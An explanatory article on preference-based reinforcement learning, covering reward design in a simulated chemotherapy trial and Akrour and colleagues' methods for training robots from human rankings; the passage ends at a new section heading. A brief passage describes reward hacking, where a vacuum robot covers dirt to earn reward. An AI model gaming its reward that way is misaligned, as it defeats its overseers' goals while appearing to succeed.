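# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Learning from Human Comparisons, and the Biases in Them

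## Why replace numerical rewards with comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to act from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program learns from numerical scores. For some tasks, the scores can be measured directly. For example, the designer of a lift controller can count the seconds people wait, and the builder of a walking robot can measure how far it gets. For many other tasks, somebody has to invent the scores, and what the program learns depends on the scores they choose.

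### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning an *agent* (the program that makes the decisions) starts in some *state*, takes an *action* and ends up in a new state, usually with some element of chance. Cancer treatment fits this description. The state is the patient's condition at the start of the month, the action is the dose of chemotherapy, and next month's condition depends on both. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its *policy*, so here a policy is a dosing rule. The sequence of states and actions that results, such as one patient's six months of treatment, is a *trajectory*:

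$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is the *return*:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two months from now is worth 8.1 today; with $\gamma = 1$ it is worth the full 10. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the possible random outcomes. It has no other information about what the treatment is for, so $r$ has to include everything the designer cares about.

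### A simulated cancer trial

In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, used this method to look for good dosing rules on simulated patients. (Trial and error on real ones is out of the question, and *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, a later review, describes a field that works mostly with simulations and old patient records.) Each virtual patient has a tumour of size $M$ and a level of toxicity $W$, which stands for how unwell the patient is. Every month for six months the patient gets a dose $D$ between 0 and 1, and the two quantities change:

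$$M_{t+1} = M_t + 0.15\max(W_t, W_0) - 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)$$
$$W_{t+1} = W_t + 0.1\max(M_t, M_0) + 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)$$

The last term in each line is the effect of the drug. A full dose takes 0.6 off the tumour in a month and adds 0.6 to toxicity, and no dose does the reverse. Through the middle terms, the tumour and toxicity each increase the other. A tumour that reaches zero stays there, and the patient counts as cured.

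Patients can also die, and the chance depends on the sum of the two quantities. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, reused the model and gave its constants. If $W$ and $M$ hold steady through a month, the probability of death in that month is

$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{\,W+M-4}\right)$$

which comes to about 13% when the sum is 2 and 63% when it is 4.

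Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients on random doses and applied Q-learning, working backwards from the last month to the first. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect from each possible dose in each state if every later dose is the best one. They then compared the learned rule with ten fixed doses on 200 new patients. Patients had a 44% chance of surviving the six months under the learned rule and 38% under the best fixed dose, 0.4 every month. Almost no patients survived on the maximum dose every month. The learned rule gave one patient, for example, doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, by which time the tumour was gone, and then almost nothing for the rest of the trial.

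### Why −60?

Zhao and colleagues had to assign a number to every possible outcome. A patient's death scored −60. Otherwise, the month's reward was the sum of a tumour score (+15 if the tumour was gone, +5 if it had shrunk by at least 0.5, −5 if it had grown by at least 0.5) and a toxicity score (+5 if toxicity had fallen by at least 0.5, −5 if it had risen by at least 0.5). They gave death a high penalty because overall survival is the main concern in most late-stage trials. That is a good reason for a large penalty, but not for choosing 60 over 40 or 600.

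The choice still matters, because the agent trades other things against it. Suppose it is the last month, and leave toxicity out of account. A cautious dose will keep the patient alive with the tumour as it is, for a reward of 0. An aggressive dose will either cure the patient, for +15, or kill the patient with probability $p$, for −60. The aggressive dose has the higher expected reward whenever

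$$15(1-p) - 60p > 0$$

so the agent will accept up to a 20% chance of killing the patient. If death scored −15, it would accept up to 50%. At −600 the limit would be about 2.4%. Only the ratios count here (multiply every reward by ten and the best policy stays the same), but the ratio of a death to a cure is exactly the thing nobody knows how to set.

It is less clear than later writers have suggested how much the treatments in this simulation depend on the −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who call the number "rather arbitrary", also write that Zhao's team had noticed a strong influence of such numbers on the results. But the 2009 paper calls the effect of changing them "unclear" and leaves the question for further work. The arithmetic above shows only that a big enough change will alter some decisions.

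Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, involves the same guesswork. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes studies that scored survival at +15 and death at −15. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used ±25 and subtracted 1 for each point by which the patient worsened on an organ failure scale. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still lists +R for survival and −R for death as a widely used baseline. When the reward depends only on survival, the size of R doesn't affect which treatment policy is best, but it can once the designer adds rewards for anything else.

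Using mortality alone as the reward also has a drawback. In *medR* (2026), a study of intensive-care records, the policy trained this way had the lowest return of those compared, both for sepsis and for ventilation. The paper's explanation is that a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one may die despite good care, so the outcome is weak evidence about any one decision. This result is evidence that the kind of reward matters, but it does not help in choosing between −15 and −60.

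### Four difficulties with hand-set rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) identifies four problems with hand-set rewards. The best known is *reward hacking*, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. In the survey's example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt can earn the same reward by covering the dirt as by removing it.

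*Reward shaping* is the practice of adding smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent toward the goal. The monthly scores for tumour and toxicity in the cancer trial are an example. Such rewards are hard to add without also changing the goal, and small details matter. Under the 2009 scoring, for example, a tumour that grows by 0.4 every month never triggers the −5, because each month's growth is below the threshold.

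An outcome that must be avoided above all else, such as a death, seems to call for a reward of minus infinity, but this fails in the tumour model. Every dose there carries some chance of death, so every policy would have an expected return of minus infinity, which would make good and bad policies indistinguishable to the agent. The designer therefore has to pick a finite number, which is where the −60 comes from.

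The fourth source is the *trade-off between objectives*. In the simulation, patients on a fixed dose of 0.2 ended with an average tumour size of 4.0 and toxicity of 0.1, while those on a dose of 0.9 ended with 0.5 and 4.4. To define a single reward, the designer has to decide how much extra toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. Usually the designer doesn't know, so they try several weightings until the resulting policy looks right.

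Comparisons require none of these numbers. An oncologist looks at two six-month treatment histories and says which one went better. She still has to weigh tumour against toxicity, but only for these two patients, without setting a general exchange rate. Wirth and colleagues argue that preferences therefore avoid arbitrary reward choices, reward shaping and trade-offs fixed in advance. This seems right for most of the problems they list, but it is doubtful for reward hacking. If the person judging the vacuum cleaner sees only the camera picture, the covered dirt will look clean to her too.

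### The formal setting

The survey's formal version of the problem is the *Markov decision process with preferences*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) It has six parts, $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. Five are familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning: the possible states $S$ and actions $A$, the probabilities $\mu$ of the starting states, the probabilities $\delta$ of moving from one state to another after an action, and the discount factor $\gamma$. The sixth, $\rho$, replaces the reward function. It describes the *judge*, which is the person, or a program standing in for one, who compares behaviours.

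For two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$. Each pair shown to the judge is a *query*, and each answer is a random draw. If $\rho$ is 0.8 for some pair, the judge would choose $\tau_1$ about eight times in ten. The agent observes the answers but not $\rho$.

Wirth and colleagues model the answers as random because people make mistakes. Occasional lapses of attention average out over enough answers, but a consistent bias does not. If an oncologist consistently favours treatments that look gentle, whatever their results, that bias is part of $\rho$, and the agent will learn it along with her other preferences. Many methods simplify further by assuming that one of the two trajectories is always preferred. With several criteria, it may be that neither trajectory is preferred, a case that Fürnkranz and colleagues handle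 with partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked.

The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the preferred trajectories likely and the rejected ones unlikely. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a given trajectory is

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

and the policy agrees with an answer $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ if $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1) > \Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$. A hair's breadth of difference would satisfy this, so the aim is to make the gap large. Since answers can also contradict one another, the agent minimises a weighted sum of its disagreements with them. In medicine one might well want to give comparisons that involve a death more weight than the rest. The methods in the survey all weight them equally, though many of them concentrate their queries on the best trajectories found so far, which has a similar effect to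 weighting.

### What the judge compares

A query can be about a single action or state instead of a whole trajectory. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that chess players have long recorded both kinds of judgement. An annotator may mark a move as excellent (!!) or as a blunder (??), and may separately mark a position as better for White or for Black. These judgements can differ, since the only move that prevents immediate defeat deserves a !! even though the position after it is still bad.

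An *action preference* is a judgment that one action is better than another in a given state, such as a dose of 0.7 over a dose of 0.4 for a particular patient. The algorithm's task is easy, since it only has to choose the preferred dose in each state and extend the pattern to states that nobody has judged. The judge's task is harder, because the better dose is the one with the better consequences months later, and she has to foresee them. If she goes by the immediate effect instead, her answers are hard to combine, because they don't show whether a small gain this month is worth a loss in the next.

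With a *state preference*, the judge says which of two conditions she would rather see the patient in. She no longer has to think about particular doses, though she still has to guess how the patient will fare afterwards. The algorithm now needs a model of the disease to predict which dose leads to which condition.

A *trajectory preference* compares two complete histories. It is the most common kind of preference in the literature and the easiest to judge, because the judge can see how everything turned out. It is also the most general, since Wirth and colleagues show in their survey that one can rewrite the other kinds as comparisons between very short trajectories. However, different starting states can distort the comparison. If one patient began with a tumour of 0.3 and the other with 1.9, the first history may look better whatever the doses were. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew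 of no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different starting states.

### Which dose deserves the credit?

Suppose two patients start out in the same condition. One gets three heavy doses and then almost nothing, while the other gets 0.4 every month, and the judge prefers the first history. The heavy opening may have made the difference, or the third dose, or the decision to cut back. The judge gives a single verdict on all twelve doses, and working out which of them led to it is the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem whenever the reward comes late, but the agent there receives a numerical reward rather than only a preference.

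Action and state preferences avoid the problem by leaving it to the judge. Some algorithms for trajectory preferences also go around it: they score each trajectory as a whole, from a few summary features, and never ask what any single step contributed. A third route is to assume that the judge's opinion of a trajectory is a sum of scores for its steps,

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t} U(s_t, a_t)$$

and to look for step scores that fit all her answers at once. One comparison says very little about any one dose. Over many comparisons, a dose that keeps turning up in the preferred histories of similar patients will end up with a high score. The methods in the survey apply no discount to this sum, so that the judge doesn't have to think about how fast the future should fade.

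$U(s, a)$ can then serve as the reward in any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but this assumes that people judge a trajectory by adding up the utilities of its steps. When Fürnkranz and colleagues compared cancer treatments, one of their criteria was the highest toxicity over the six months. A judge who uses this criterion breaks the assumption, because a maximum is not a sum of monthly scores. So does a judge who takes into account something about the patient that the state leaves out.

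### What the algorithm learns

The most direct alternative to learning step scores from the judge's answers is to learn only a *policy*. One such method keeps a pool of candidate policies, generates trajectories from each, has the judge compare the results, and derives new candidates from the winners. It needs a great many answers because the comparison between two policies can't be reused to evaluate the next two.

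Another option is to learn the *preference relation*, using a model that predicts which of two actions the judge would favour in any given state. With four possible doses, the model predicts the winner of each of the six pairs, and the agent gives the dose that wins most often. Neither the judge nor the model has to score a dose in absolute terms.

Most of the methods in the survey learn a *utility function*, a score $U(\tau)$ that is higher for the trajectory the judge prefers. Akrour and colleagues trained robots from rankings this way. With this function, the agent can score new trajectories without asking the judge, which saves many queries, but any errors in the function carry over into the policy.

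A utility function also consists of numbers, so it brings back part of the original problem. Suppose a judge always prefers a cure to a stable tumour, and a stable tumour to death. Scores of 15, 0 and −60 fit her answers perfectly, but so do 15, 0 and −600, and the agent will take very different risks under the two. Her ranking alone doesn't determine how much risk of death a cure is worth. In the Bradley–Terry model, which later methods for neural networks adopted, the gap between two scores is calculated from how often the judge picks one option over the other.

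### Showing and judging

Another well-known way to avoid writing down a reward is to have an expert show the agent what to do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the expert supplies trajectories and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain them. This is closely related to learning from preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary 2013 survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treats a demonstration as an implicit preference for the demonstrated behaviour over all others.

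Preference-based methods demand less of the person than most inverse reinforcement learning methods, which assume that the demonstrations are optimal or close to it. For the cancer trial, that would take an oncologist who already knew the best dosing rule, which would leave little reason to run the trial. A judge only has to recognise the better of two results, even if neither is good. Wirth and colleagues add that an agent with only demonstrations cannot ask about behaviour the expert never showed, so it cannot improve on the expert. Xu, Kamra and Liu applied preference-based methods to simulated cancer and sepsis patients without any demonstrations; their algorithm learned its reward function from treatment goals.

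A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison. It lays out a whole course of action, while a choice between two options gives at most one bit. An agent that learns from comparisons therefore needs either a judge willing to answer very many queries or a good way to choose them.

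## How did Akrour and colleagues train robots from rankings alone?

Between 2011 and 2014, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, three computer scientists at Université Paris-Sud, looked for ways to train a robot with a few dozen comparisons and no rewards. Sebag and Schoenauer were supervising Akrour's doctoral thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014). They hoped to apply the work to swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots do a job together.

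### Why nobody could write the reward

The designer of a robot swarm usually knows what the whole group should achieve, such as joining up into one larger machine, but doesn't know how each robot should behave, which is what a reward has to specify. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* compared the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony accomplishes a given task. Because the right behaviour is unknown, nobody can demonstrate it either, and even a person who knew it would struggle to act it out with a robot's short-range sensors and two motors.

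Simulation doesn't help much either. The computation it requires grows faster than the number of robots, and its results may not apply to real robots, which differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances. The remaining option is to train on the robots themselves, with a person judging which attempts went better.

### Demonstrate, rank, update, search

Preference-Based Policy Learning, the 2011 method, repeats four steps:

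1. The robot demonstrates a policy by running it for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The judge ranks this demonstration against the earlier ones.
3. The robot fits a utility function to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot searches for a policy that scores well on this function and demonstrates the best one it finds.

Step 4 saves the judge's time. The robot makes random changes to its best policy, runs the changed versions by itself and scores them with the utility function. In one experiment, it tried 70 policies this way for every one it demonstrated.

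A robot following a random policy rarely does anything worth ranking. Akrour and colleagues therefore had the robot start by finding a policy that took it through as wide a range of situations as possible, and then a second policy as different as possible from the first. But after the first few demonstrations, runs that began with random policies did about as well.

### Scoring behaviour instead of parameters

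The policy in these experiments was a small neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. It had 121 adjustable weights, and a few dozen rankings are far too few to learn a utility function of those weights, because the function is so erratic. A tiny change in one weight may make the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle, which changes everything it does afterward. Two almost identical sets of weights can therefore produce one excellent trajectory and one useless one.

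The judge sees only what the robot does, so the utility function is defined over behaviour. At every time step, the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands. If the record differs from every stored one by more than a set amount (0.45 on at least one sensor or motor, in the experiments), the robot stores it as a new *sensorimotor state*. One such state might correspond to "wall close on the left, driving straight ahead". The robot then summarises a trajectory as the share of time it spent in each state.

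This works without anyone telling the robot about goals, obstacles or distances. But the summary discards the order of events, and the number of states grows exponentially as the stored records become more finely spaced. The 2011 experiments used fewer than 1,000 states.

### From rankings to weights

Write $u$ for the list of time shares and $w$ for a list of weights, one for each sensorimotor state. The utility of a trajectory is

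$$U(u) = \langle w, u\rangle = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

which is the average score of the states the robot passed through. This is a version of the assumption that people judge a trajectory by adding up its steps, and it has the same weakness.

To find the weights, the robot solves a *ranking support-vector problem*. For every pair in which the judge preferred $u_i$ to $u_j$, the preferred trajectory should score at least 1 more than the other, and among all weights that achieve this the robot takes the smallest:

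$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, u_i\rangle - \langle w, u_j\rangle \ge 1 - \xi_{ij},\;\; \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

The slack $\xi_{ij}$ allows a constraint to be violated, with a penalty weighted by $C$. Without slack, two contradictory answers would leave the problem with no solution.

Suppose there are only two states, and the judge prefers a trajectory with shares (0.4, 0.6) to one with (0.7, 0.3). The difference between them is (−0.3, 0.3). The smallest weights that give this difference a score of 1 point in the same direction:

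$$w = \frac{(-0.3,\ 0.3)}{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx (-1.67,\ 1.67)$$

(This holds if $C$ is above about 5.6; below that, it is cheaper to pay for some slack.) The preferred trajectory now scores 0.33 and the other −0.67, a gap of exactly 1. A new trajectory with shares (0.2, 0.8) scores

$$-1.67\times 0.2 + 1.67\times 0.8 \approx 1.00$$

so the robot expects the judge to like it better than both, although nobody has judged it.

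A state the robot has never visited has a weight of zero. If a policy spends a fifth of its time in a new third state, with shares (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), it scores only 0.67, even if the new state is the goal. A robot that only maximised utility would therefore have little reason to visit new states. To correct for this, the 2011 method adds a bonus for differing from all earlier demonstrations. The bonus grows whenever a demonstration beats every previous one and shrinks after failures.

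### The maze and the pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues designed their method for robots without simulators, but they tested it in a simulator, with a program as the judge, to make the experiments reproducible. They averaged all results over 41 runs.

In the first of two tasks, a robot had to cross a maze. Its sensors reached only 6 cm, so they couldn't distinguish between places far from a wall. The simulated judge preferred the policy that got closer to the exit or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was small. The robot reached the exit after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that showed the judge every candidate policy, without filtering them through a utility function, needed 140.

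In the other task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other, which is hard because their sensors barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. On this task, the method was about ten times as fast as the version without a utility function.

When the researchers fitted the utility function to the network's weights instead of to behaviour, the advantage in the maze disappeared. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so this is the best evidence for their choice of representation. Novelty search, which doesn't use the judge's preferences and selects policies only for being unlike earlier ones, did badly on both tasks. But it found an optimal policy sooner on a 4 × 4 grid, after about 20 steps compared with 30, so exploration alone may be enough on a very small problem.

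A human judge has more work to do than the figure of 39 demonstrations suggests. She has to remember the earlier demonstrations and rank each new one against them, and placing one in a list of 38 can take six comparisons.

### How APRIL chooses a query

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced this to one comparison per demonstration, between the new trajectory and the best one so far. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the robot's choice of what to demonstrate matters a great deal. APRIL (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning) replaces the novelty bonus with a calculation of the expected gain from each possible demonstration.

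After a few answers, many different weight vectors still agree with everything the judge has said. Call the set of them $W$, the best demonstration so far $u^*$ and a candidate $u$. If the true weights are $w$, the judge will pick whichever of the two has the higher utility, and the robot will end up with that one. It doesn't know $w$, so it averages over $W$. The result is the *expected utility of selection*:

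$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w\in W}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^*\rangle)\big]$$

The candidate divides $W$ into two parts, $W^+$, where it wins, and $W^-$, where it loses. The same quantity is therefore

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = P(W^+)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w,u\rangle \mid W^+\big] + P(W^-)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w,u^*\rangle \mid W^-\big]$$

A small example shows why this encourages exploration. Suppose only two weight vectors are left, both equally likely, and the best demonstration so far scores 0.5 under each. A safe candidate scores 0.6 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 0.6. A risky candidate scores 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Its average score is only 0.5, but if its true score is 0.1, the judge will reject it and the robot will keep the earlier demonstration, which scores 0.5. The risky candidate's expected utility of selection is therefore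 (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so the robot shows that one.

The criterion comes from online recommendation, where a system shows a customer several products and the customer picks one. A more ambitious approach would estimate how good the best possible trajectory will be after the query is answered, but this requires solving two complete optimisation problems for every candidate query. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under very general assumptions the most informative set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, explains the intuition that a good set of recommendations has to be diverse, and diverse options make a good question.

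### Two approximations

With hundreds of sensorimotor states, averaging over $W^+$ and $W^-$ is not feasible, so Akrour and colleagues made two approximations. They replaced the average weight vector of each part with the solution of the ranking problem above, adding the judge's hypothetical answer as one more constraint. The solution is $w^+$ if the candidate wins and $w^-$ if it loses. Geometrically, this replaces each part's centre of mass with the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it.

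They also needed the probability of each part. For this they took $1/F$, where $F$ is the minimum that the ranking problem reaches. A high $F$ means that the hypothetical answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The approximate criterion, averaged over several trajectories $u$ of the candidate policy, is

$$\mathrm{AEUS} = \frac{1}{F(w^+)}\langle w^+,u\rangle + \frac{1}{F(w^-)}\langle w^-,u^*\rangle$$

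In the two-state example, the best trajectory was (0.4, 0.6) and the candidate is (0.2, 0.8). If the judge prefers the candidate, weights of (−2.5, 2.5) satisfy both answers, and $F$ is 6.25. If she rejects it, no weights can satisfy both, because one answer implies that more time in the second state is better and the other implies that it is worse. With $C = 100$, the value used for APRIL, $F$ is then about 169. The inverses of these two values of $F$ are 0.16 and 0.006, so under the criterion a win for the candidate counts as about 27 times as likely as a loss. Such contradictions are less of a concern in practice, where there are far more states than answers.

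The approximation is not guaranteed to be near the optimum. Akrour and colleagues tested it on artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, in which the program had to find a good point among 1,000 random ones. It performed almost as well as an estimate that used 10,000 sampled weight vectors and required much more computation. Both got worse as the number of dimensions grew, and choosing queries at random came to work about as well.

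### Fifteen answers against one demonstration

Akrour and colleagues then used two standard problems to compare APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's trajectory. In *mountain car*, a car starts at rest and has to reach the top of a hill. The other problem was the cancer simulation, which they extended to twelve months, adding random noise to the patient's condition. They ran each experiment 101 times with simulated judges.

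| Task | What the simulated judge preferred | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Reaching the top sooner, or getting closer to it | 7 iterations | about 15 |
| Cancer treatment | Lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end | 2 iterations | about 15 |

CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on either task in the time allowed. Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, adds that the demonstration given to inverse reinforcement learning was the best of 1,000 trajectories, and concludes that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback. Sebag's slides also show APRIL well ahead of the 2011 method on the cancer problem, which suggests that the choice of queries accounts for much of the gain.

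Fifteen bits is remarkably little feedback, but every answer was correct because the judge in the cancer test was a formula, which counted one unit of toxicity as exactly as bad as one unit of tumour. The experiment therefore measures how many correct comparisons APRIL needs, but it doesn't test whether an oncologist could supply them.

### What happened with real judges

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag acknowledge in their 2013 paper *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that the assumption of perfect answers hardly holds with real robots in the laboratory. *Interactive Robot Education*, which they published the same year, describes what went wrong in one case. An e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, had to drive up to another robot as if to dock with it. The researchers reduced the camera image to 16 states: five distances times three directions, plus one for "no target in sight".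 They judged the robot's behavior themselves, touching its front sensors for "better than the best so far" and its rear sensors for "worse".

In all five runs, five judgements were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the target. In one run, the judge made a mistake at the third judgement, preferring a trajectory that had spent much less time at the goal. The weight of "no target in sight" rose above all the others, and the next policy took the robot off course, but it was back on course after one more judgement.

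In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues argue that judges are most likely to make mistakes at the beginning and end of training. Early on, every demonstration is bad. If the robot spins on the spot in one and gets stuck against a wall in another, a judge may see no reason to prefer either, yet the robot needs to learn which is slightly less bad. Late in training, both demonstrations are good and differ only slightly, so a judge can easily rank them the wrong way round.

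Each difficulty appeared in the 2013 experiments. With the e-puck robot, some pairs of trajectories were so equally unsatisfactory that Akrour and colleagues added a third answer, "neither better nor worse". The robot records this answer as two opposite preferences, which favours utility functions that score both trajectories about the same. In a simulated grid world, the robot kept exploring too widely during the last 30 of the 60 judgements. The researchers tentatively suggested that this happened because their simulated judge rewarded reaching the goal early but not staying there. They concluded that a judge must also be able to tell good behaviour from very good behaviour.

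### Competence and consistency

A judge is competent if her answers fit her goal, and consistent if they fit one another. She can be one without the other, and the robot cannot detect when this happens because it receives only her answers.

Suppose a judge wants the e-puck to dock but always prefers whichever run looks smoother. Her answers never conflict, and a single set of weights may explain all of them, so the robot cannot distinguish her from an ideal judge. Another judge may contradict herself because her attention slipped, she changed her mind about the task, or a colleague took over halfway through. The robot cannot tell these causes apart either. *Programming by Feedback* therefore uses a single measure of how far to rely on the answers.

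### The ridge noise model

Let $z = \langle w^*, y - y'\rangle$ be the difference in true utility between two demonstrations $y$ and $y'$, where $w^*$ stands for the judge's true weights. The *ridge noise model*, which Akrour and colleagues had already used in 2013, assumes that the judge is always right when the difference exceeds some threshold $\delta$. Below it, the chance of an error rises steadily until, at $z = 0$, she is guessing:

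$$P(y \succ y') = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -\delta \\[2pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{z}{2\delta} & -\delta \le z \le \delta \\[4pt] 1 & z > \delta \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, she gets a difference of 0.2 right 70% of the time.

Nobody knows $\delta$, so the model treats every value between 0 and some maximum $M$ as equally likely and takes the average. For a positive $z$ smaller than $M$, the thresholds below $z$ give a certain answer and the rest give the middle line of the formula:

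$$\frac1M\left[\int_0^{z} 1\,d\delta + \int_z^M\left(\frac12+\frac{z}{2\delta}\right)d\delta\right] = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

Negative differences work the same way, so the general form is

$$P(y\succ y') = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

with the natural logarithm and with $z$ capped at $\pm M$. If $M = 1$, the judge prefers the better option with probability 0.60 when the difference is 0.05, 0.76 when it is 0.2, and 0.92 when it is 0.5. This captures the difficulty at both ends of training, since in either case the two demonstrations have nearly the same utility.

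The researchers let the threshold vary from one judgement to the next, because if it were a fixed trait of the judge, one unusually large mistake might stop the robot from ever identifying her preferences. Each answer multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the value in the formula. A vector that predicted the answer by a margin of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.76, and one that predicted the opposite by the same margin gets 0.24. A wrong answer of this size shifts the odds between the two vectors by a factor of about three, and a correct one can shift them back, which explains how the e-puck could recover from a mistake so quickly.

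### Choosing queries for an unreliable judge

The robot can choose which trajectories to show as if the judge never made mistakes, as long as it allows for her mistakes when it updates the weights. In principle, it should allow for them in both steps, but Akrour and colleagues proved that noise lowers the expected utility of selection by at most about $M/19.6$. When the difference in utility between two trajectories is small, picking the wrong one loses little utility, and when it is large, the judge rarely picks the wrong one. The expected loss is greatest at a difference of about $0.28M$, where she errs 18% of the time.

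They kept APRIL's practice of always comparing the new demonstration with the best one so far. The best possible pair to compare may not include that one, but this way the judge watches only one new trajectory each time, and the computation is much easier. However, she has to compare the new demonstration with one she remembers.

### Distrust makes the judge worse

Akrour and colleagues tested the noise model in a grid world with 25 squares, averaging over 21 runs. One value of $M$ set how often the simulated judge made mistakes, and another set how unreliable the learning program assumed her to be. Learning speed depended mostly on the judge's actual reliability.

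The judge's error rate also depended on what the program assumed about her. With her own $M$ fixed at 0.25, she made more mistakes when the program assumed a value of 1 than when it assumed the correct one. Assuming the higher value makes the program give each answer less weight, so it learns more slowly and keeps showing her pairs of poor trajectories that are hard to tell apart, which are the pairs judges get wrong. Better trajectories are easier to compare, and a program that relies on a good judge finds them sooner. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, report that in the short run a program that gave more weight to a mildly incompetent judge's answers did better than one that gave less weight to a more competent judge's answers.

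In every setting, the program either estimated the judge's reliability correctly or underestimated it, so the results don't show that more trust is always better. Overestimating the judge's reliability, which the researchers never tested, is the more dangerous error when the answers are bad. Sebag's own advice in 2013 was that "a bit of care is helpful; not too much".

### Pole, bicycle and Nao

The other experiments in *Programming by Feedback* needed few judgements. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took two on average, whatever the noise settings, and keeping a simulated bicycle upright took about 15. Akrour and colleagues compare these results with those of *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), whose method needed about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. That method shows the judge short runs that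 start from the same state. Such runs are easier to watch and judge, but the method relies on knowing which starting states are worth looking at.

The team also trained a real robot, the 58 cm tall humanoid Nao, to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. Each demonstration lasted ten steps, and the robot had three possible actions. Averaged over five runs, training took 10 judgements with 13 states and 24 with 20 states. In the 20-state version, reaching the target took at least ten steps, the full length of a demonstration.

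These numbers are low partly because the program had to learn only the judge's preferences from the rankings. It already knew how actions change the state, or had estimated this from recorded data, using 1,000 random steps for the Nao and 33,000 for the pole. A handful of features described the pole's behaviour, and one of them was placed right at the balanced position. In 2024, Akrour put the number of judgements needed with neural networks and no such preparation at 500 or more, orders of magnitude above the early methods.

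### Errors that the model leaves out

Akrour and colleagues wrote on their conference poster for *Programming by Feedback* that "all experts (and us) made mistakes". The ridge model accounts for confusion between options of similar value, but not for several other kinds of mistake.

The formula assumes, for example, that nobody misjudges a difference larger than $M$. But a judge who looks away, or touches the rear sensors instead of the front ones, can get any pair wrong. If she does so when the true difference is $M$ or more, the formula gives her true weights a probability of zero. Each later answer only multiplies that zero, so the probability can never recover. A larger $M$ guards against this but slows learning.

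Systematic bias is a harder problem because it doesn't average out. If a judge always prefers smooth driving, the robot will treat her taste as part of $w^*$, and each further answer will increase its confidence in that estimate. Setting a higher $M$ delays this but doesn't prevent it.

The model also assumes that a $w^*$ exists. Sebag and colleagues list what it ignores about people: they adapt, they are kind, and they often construct a preference only when asked. A kind judge might call a hopeless attempt "better" to encourage the robot. A judge who adapts may be harder to please after twenty demonstrations than after two. Letting the threshold vary makes the method more tolerant of such changes, but it still looks for one set of weights behind all the answers.

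In the grid-world experiment the judge was a program, so, as Sebag and colleagues point out, there were no psychological effects. The program's extra mistakes came only from the pairs it was given to compare. Akrour and colleagues suspected that people would react more strongly. A person who watches one poor demonstration after another may become discouraged and answer carelessly, and so receive still worse demonstrations.

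## How did Fürnkranz and colleagues do without numbers altogether?

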